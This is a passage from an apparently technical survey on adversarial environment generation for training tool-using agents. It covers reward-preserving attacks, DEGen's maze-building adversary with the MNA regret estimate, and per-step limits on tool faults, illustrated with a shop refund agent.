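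Reuse also makes the feedback less current, because the designer learns from the results only after the agent has finished training on a set of environments. The regret term reflects the agent's ability at the start of that training, while the band term averages over all of it. If the agent learns to use a substitute tool after the first 20 of its 128 attempts, the designer could still receive the full regret term for a fault the agent has already learned to handle.

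## Reward-preserving attacks and DEGen: limiting an adversary that acts during the episode

PAIRED, *GenEnv* and *SPADE* all finish building an environment before the agent enters it. A tool emulator instead writes each reply when the call arrives, so it can choose the most damaging fault based on what the agent has done. Two projects from January 2026 study adversaries that act during the episode. Reward-preserving attacks limit the damage an adversary may do at each step, while DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation) changes how the adversary earns its reward. The first project trained a simulated running robot and the second used mazes and box-pushing puzzles, so neither involved tools.

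### The same fault at step 2 and at step 9

Suppose the shop can refund a customer by card or by store credit, and the checker accepts either. Choosing a method locks the order to it. If the emulator blocks the card tool at step 2, the agent can still give store credit. But if the agent chooses the card at step 9 and the emulator then blocks the card tool, no policy can complete the refund.

Faults can also add up. Blocking the card tool does little harm on its own, but blocking store credit as well makes the task impossible. Longer tasks can accumulate more faults if each eligible tool step has its own chance of a fault, as in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026).

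Tests often miss late and repeated faults. Kraishan injected one fault per run, at a median of step 3, while the reference solutions had a median of seven calls. Problems that arise late may be hard to undo. In a pilot analysis of long tool-use tasks, *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 95% of failed runs were still unrecoverable after the agent went back one step, and 76% after it went back four. That analysis studied poor tool choices, not injected faults.

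### How much reward must stay reachable

An earlier method, from *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), restricts the adversary to environments in which the best response earns at least a return of λ. This is a condition on the whole environment. Schott and colleagues set a condition for every state s and action a:

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α × [Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

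Each Q is the expected return after the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Q_normal assumes no attacks, Q_worst assumes the worst attack within the limits the designers set, and Q_attack assumes the attack under consideration and a policy adapted to it. The designers choose α between 0 and 1. If the refund always succeeds without attacks and never succeeds under the worst one, α = 0.6 means an attack must leave at least a 60% chance of success.

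The table applies this floor to the five refund faults. The floor is 0.54 for the current agent, assuming it succeeds 90% of the time with working tools.

| Fault | Best policy's success | Permitted? | Current agent's success | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timeout | 1.0 | yes | 0.6 | yes |
| 2. Blocked lookup with a substitute | 0.9 | yes | 0.2 | no |
| 3. Total blockage | 0 | no | 0 | no |
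| 4. False "no such order" | 0.8 | yes | 0.1 | no |
| 5. Coin flip | 0.5 | no | 0.5 | no |

The definition uses the best policy, so it permits the false "no such order" reply, which is solvable but unfair. In practice the best policy is unknown, so Schott and colleagues substitute a slowly updated copy of the agent. The rule would then forbid the blocked lookup until the agent had learned another way to recover from it. Lowering α to 0.2 would permit the blocked lookup, but also the coin flip.

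The definition limits accumulated damage because Q_attack includes the effects of all later attacks. If later faults already remove the allowed 40% of the agent's chance of success, an earlier fault must not reduce it further. A simpler rule that let each fault remove 40% of the remaining chance would leave only 22% of the original chance after three faults.

The choice of worst attack affects what the agent learns. If the worst attack reduces every action's return to the same minimum, the floor keeps the actions in their original order, so the agent learns to recover from attacks but not to avoid risky routes. For example, an emulator that can block everything makes the worst case zero on every route, so the agent has no reason to prefer one with a backup. With a milder worst attack, the agent switches to a safer action when the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss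 in normal return, ignoring a small correction. At α = 0.6, a route that lowers normal success by 0.10 must raise worst-case success by more than 0.15 for the agent to choose it.

### Setting the strength of each attack

In the experiments, the adversary slightly changes the robot's sensor readings. An existing method picks the direction of the change, and a learned value estimate, called a critic, determines its size. The critic predicts the return if an attack of a given size happens now and later attacks follow the rule. The algorithm considers 40 sizes, each 75% of the one before, and picks the largest whose predicted return meets the floor. A second critic estimates the return with no attacks and the return with constant attacks at maximum strength, and these two estimates determine the floor.

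The algorithm then draws the actual size at random, with 99% of draws below the limit. The rest are allowed to exceed it because Schott and colleagues found that occasional very hard attacks helped training. A robot may recover from one bad reading, but a single excessive tool fault could permanently block the refund. If 1% of calls had such a fault, about 18% of 20-call episodes would contain at least one.

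Schott and colleagues trained HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running robot, for 20 million steps without attacks and 30 million with them, repeating each configuration three times. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 were robust across a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength. Drawing strengths uniformly at random gave broader robustness but did worse than α = 0.6, both with and without attacks. Under other types of attack, some baselines did slightly better at particular strengths. The researchers tuned three settings for their method and only one for the random baseline, so tuning may explain part of their method's lead.

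These attacks changed only what the robot observed. The most similar tool fault is a wrong reply that leaves the database unchanged. Blocking a tool changes what the agent's actions do, and the researchers left training against attacks of that kind to future work. They did calculate one example in a small grid world with known rules. The agent avoided the path to the goal when it planned against the worst changes to its movement, but it could reach the goal when it planned with α = 0.3.

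### Three tools and two blocks

For a small set of tools, a program can check reachability exactly. Suppose the agent needs a lookup tool to read the order, then either the card tool or the store-credit tool to issue the refund. The emulator may block two tools, each for the rest of the episode, and the agent can see which are blocked. A per-step rule permits a block only if the agent can still complete the refund from its current position.

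| Point in the episode | Already blocked | Block the lookup? | Block the card tool? | Block store credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | refuse | permit | permit |
| Agent has read the order | nothing | permit | permit | permit |
| Agent has read the order | store credit | permit | refuse | already blocked |
| Agent has locked the refund to the card | nothing | permit | refuse | permit |

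A rule that only counted blocks would permit all three blocks that the per-step rule refuses. At the start, blocking the lookup alone makes the task impossible, as do any two blocks, but blocking the lookup is harmless once the agent has read the order. *Bench2Robust* also limits faults by count, but its limit covers only temporary faults, so a later call still works.

If the agent could not see which tools were blocked, the per-step rule could still let the emulator trap it. Suppose the emulator blocks store credit at the start, and the agent then locks the refund to store credit. The rule permits the block because a policy that chose the card would have succeeded. Schott and colleagues' definition is stricter because it covers every action. It rules out the block because choosing store credit leads to success when all the tools work and to certain failure under the block. This protection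 depends on measuring normal success with every tool working. If the designers measured it with store credit already blocked, choosing store credit would have a normal value of zero, leaving no reward to preserve.

### Estimating success after each candidate fault

In a larger shop, designers would need to estimate the chance of success after each fault the emulator might choose. One way is to copy the current state and let the agent continue from it many times. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for a coding agent, using 15,576 continuations to analyse 47 failed runs, about 331 per run. They could rebuild the recorded states in only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because some programs printed values that changed each time. Copying a shop's database should be easier than rebuilding those states.

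Doing this before every fault would take too many runs. An episode with 20 calls, five candidate faults per call and eight continuations per fault would need 800 extra partial runs. Eight continuations also leave a lot of uncertainty. Under the confidence bound that Shen and colleagues use, eight failures in eight continuations are still compatible with a 25% chance of success, and 24 failures in 24 with a chance of about 10%. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot policies, used four continuations per point. If the true success rate were 30%, all four would fail 24% of the time.

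A learned critic would take less compute once trained. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains a model to predict an agent's chance of success after each action. Li and colleagues train one to compare possible next tool calls, using logged runs, a synthetic simulator and a language model's comparisons. Neither model predicts success after a tool fault. A critic for faults would need training episodes with many kinds of fault, including ones it should later refuse, because it has to learn how much damage they do.

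Like a validity judge, the critic would need the emulator's record of blocked tools. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a log may contain a call whose external effect is still uncertain, so the critic would also need to know whether a refund has gone through.

An adversary that picks the most damaging permitted fault would tend to find faults for which the critic overestimates success, much as StressSim's search could find cases that a validity judge misjudges. Designers could run real continuations from a sample of the chosen faults to check the critic's estimates, then retrain it on the results.

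### DEGen: building the maze as the agent explores

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) let the adversary build a maze while the agent explores it. The agent sees a 5-by-5 area in front of it. Before each move, the adversary fills any unfilled squares in view with walls, floor or objects, and it can't change them later. A tool emulator could follow a similar rule by inventing an order's status when the agent first asks for it and keeping that status afterwards.

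An adversary that builds the whole maze before the agent starts gets a single score at the end. That score also depends on chance, and it is hard to tell from it which walls mattered, since the agent may never have seen some of them. DEGen divides the score among the agent's steps and credits each of the adversary's choices with the part earned before its next choice. For an emulator, this would tie the reward more closely to the fault that caused the agent's difficulty.

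The score is a new estimate of regret called maximised negative advantage, or MNA. It uses the agent's predicted return V at each step. If the prediction rises during a run, a better policy could have earned at least the higher amount, assuming that the predictions are accurate and the environment has no randomness. Leaving out discounting and rewards along the way, MNA calculates the following for step t and a look-ahead of n steps:

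G = highest V from step t to step t + n − V at step t + n

Suppose the refund agent's predicted success is 0.6 at the start, 0.9 after it finds the order, and 0.2 after it picks the wrong tool. With a two-step look-ahead from the start, G is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. MNA combines different look-aheads, averages over the run, and sets the score to zero if the agent has never solved the level.

The assumption of no randomness matters for tool faults. With the coin flip, predicted success starts at 0.5, then drops to 0 on tails or rises to 1 on heads. Over the whole run, G is 0.5 on tails and 0 on heads, so it averages 0.25 even though the true regret is zero.

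### Results in larger mazes

Mead and colleagues trained agents eight times with each method and tested them on hand-designed levels. In the key mazes, the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door, and in Sokoban, it had to push boxes to marked squares. The table shows the share of test attempts that succeeded. All methods except random levels use MNA.

| Training levels | Random levels | Random levels with replay | Replay with edited levels | DEGen |
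|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mazes, 13 × 13 | 76% | 92% | 91% | 96% |
| Key mazes, 13 × 13 | 52% | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| Key mazes, 17 × 17 | not tested | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| Key mazes, 21 × 21 | not tested | 43% | 31% | 80% |
| Sokoban, 9 × 9 | 0% | 36% | 21% | 49% |

An adversary that used MNA but built each maze in advance reached only 34% on ordinary mazes and 8% on the small key mazes. DEGen outperformed replay most clearly in the largest mazes, where random generation rarely produced a level that required the key. PAIRED did very poorly on key mazes, which Mead and colleagues attribute to its antagonist also failing to learn to use keys.

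MNA also improved replay without DEGen in the small key mazes, where replay solved 84% with MNA, compared with 29% and 3% with two older estimates. In Sokoban, however, replay with edited levels solved 51% with an older estimate and only 21% with MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that MNA helps less there because most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the solvable ones are already hard. Random combinations of tool blocks could have the same problem.

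DEGen took about 26 hours per training run, compared with 7 for replay and 24 for PAIRED.

### Solvability is encouraged, not guaranteed

DEGen's adversary can still wall off the goal. No check prevents it from building such a level, but it gets no reward if the agent never solves the level. This zero reward is essential, because rewarding the adversary for falls in the agent's predicted chance of success would not deter it from blocking the goal completely. Shen and colleagues show that the falls in a failed run, minus any rises, add up to the agent's initial chance of success. An adversary rewarded for that total would do best by making sure the agent failed.

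The rule also penalises hard levels that the agent hasn't solved yet. A level decided by a coin flip usually passes, because the agent succeeds whenever the refund tool works.

Mead and colleagues did not test irreversible mistakes. In their mazes the agent can walk back, and in Sokoban it has a reset action that returns every box to its starting place. A refund agent has no reset action after it locks an order to the wrong payment method.
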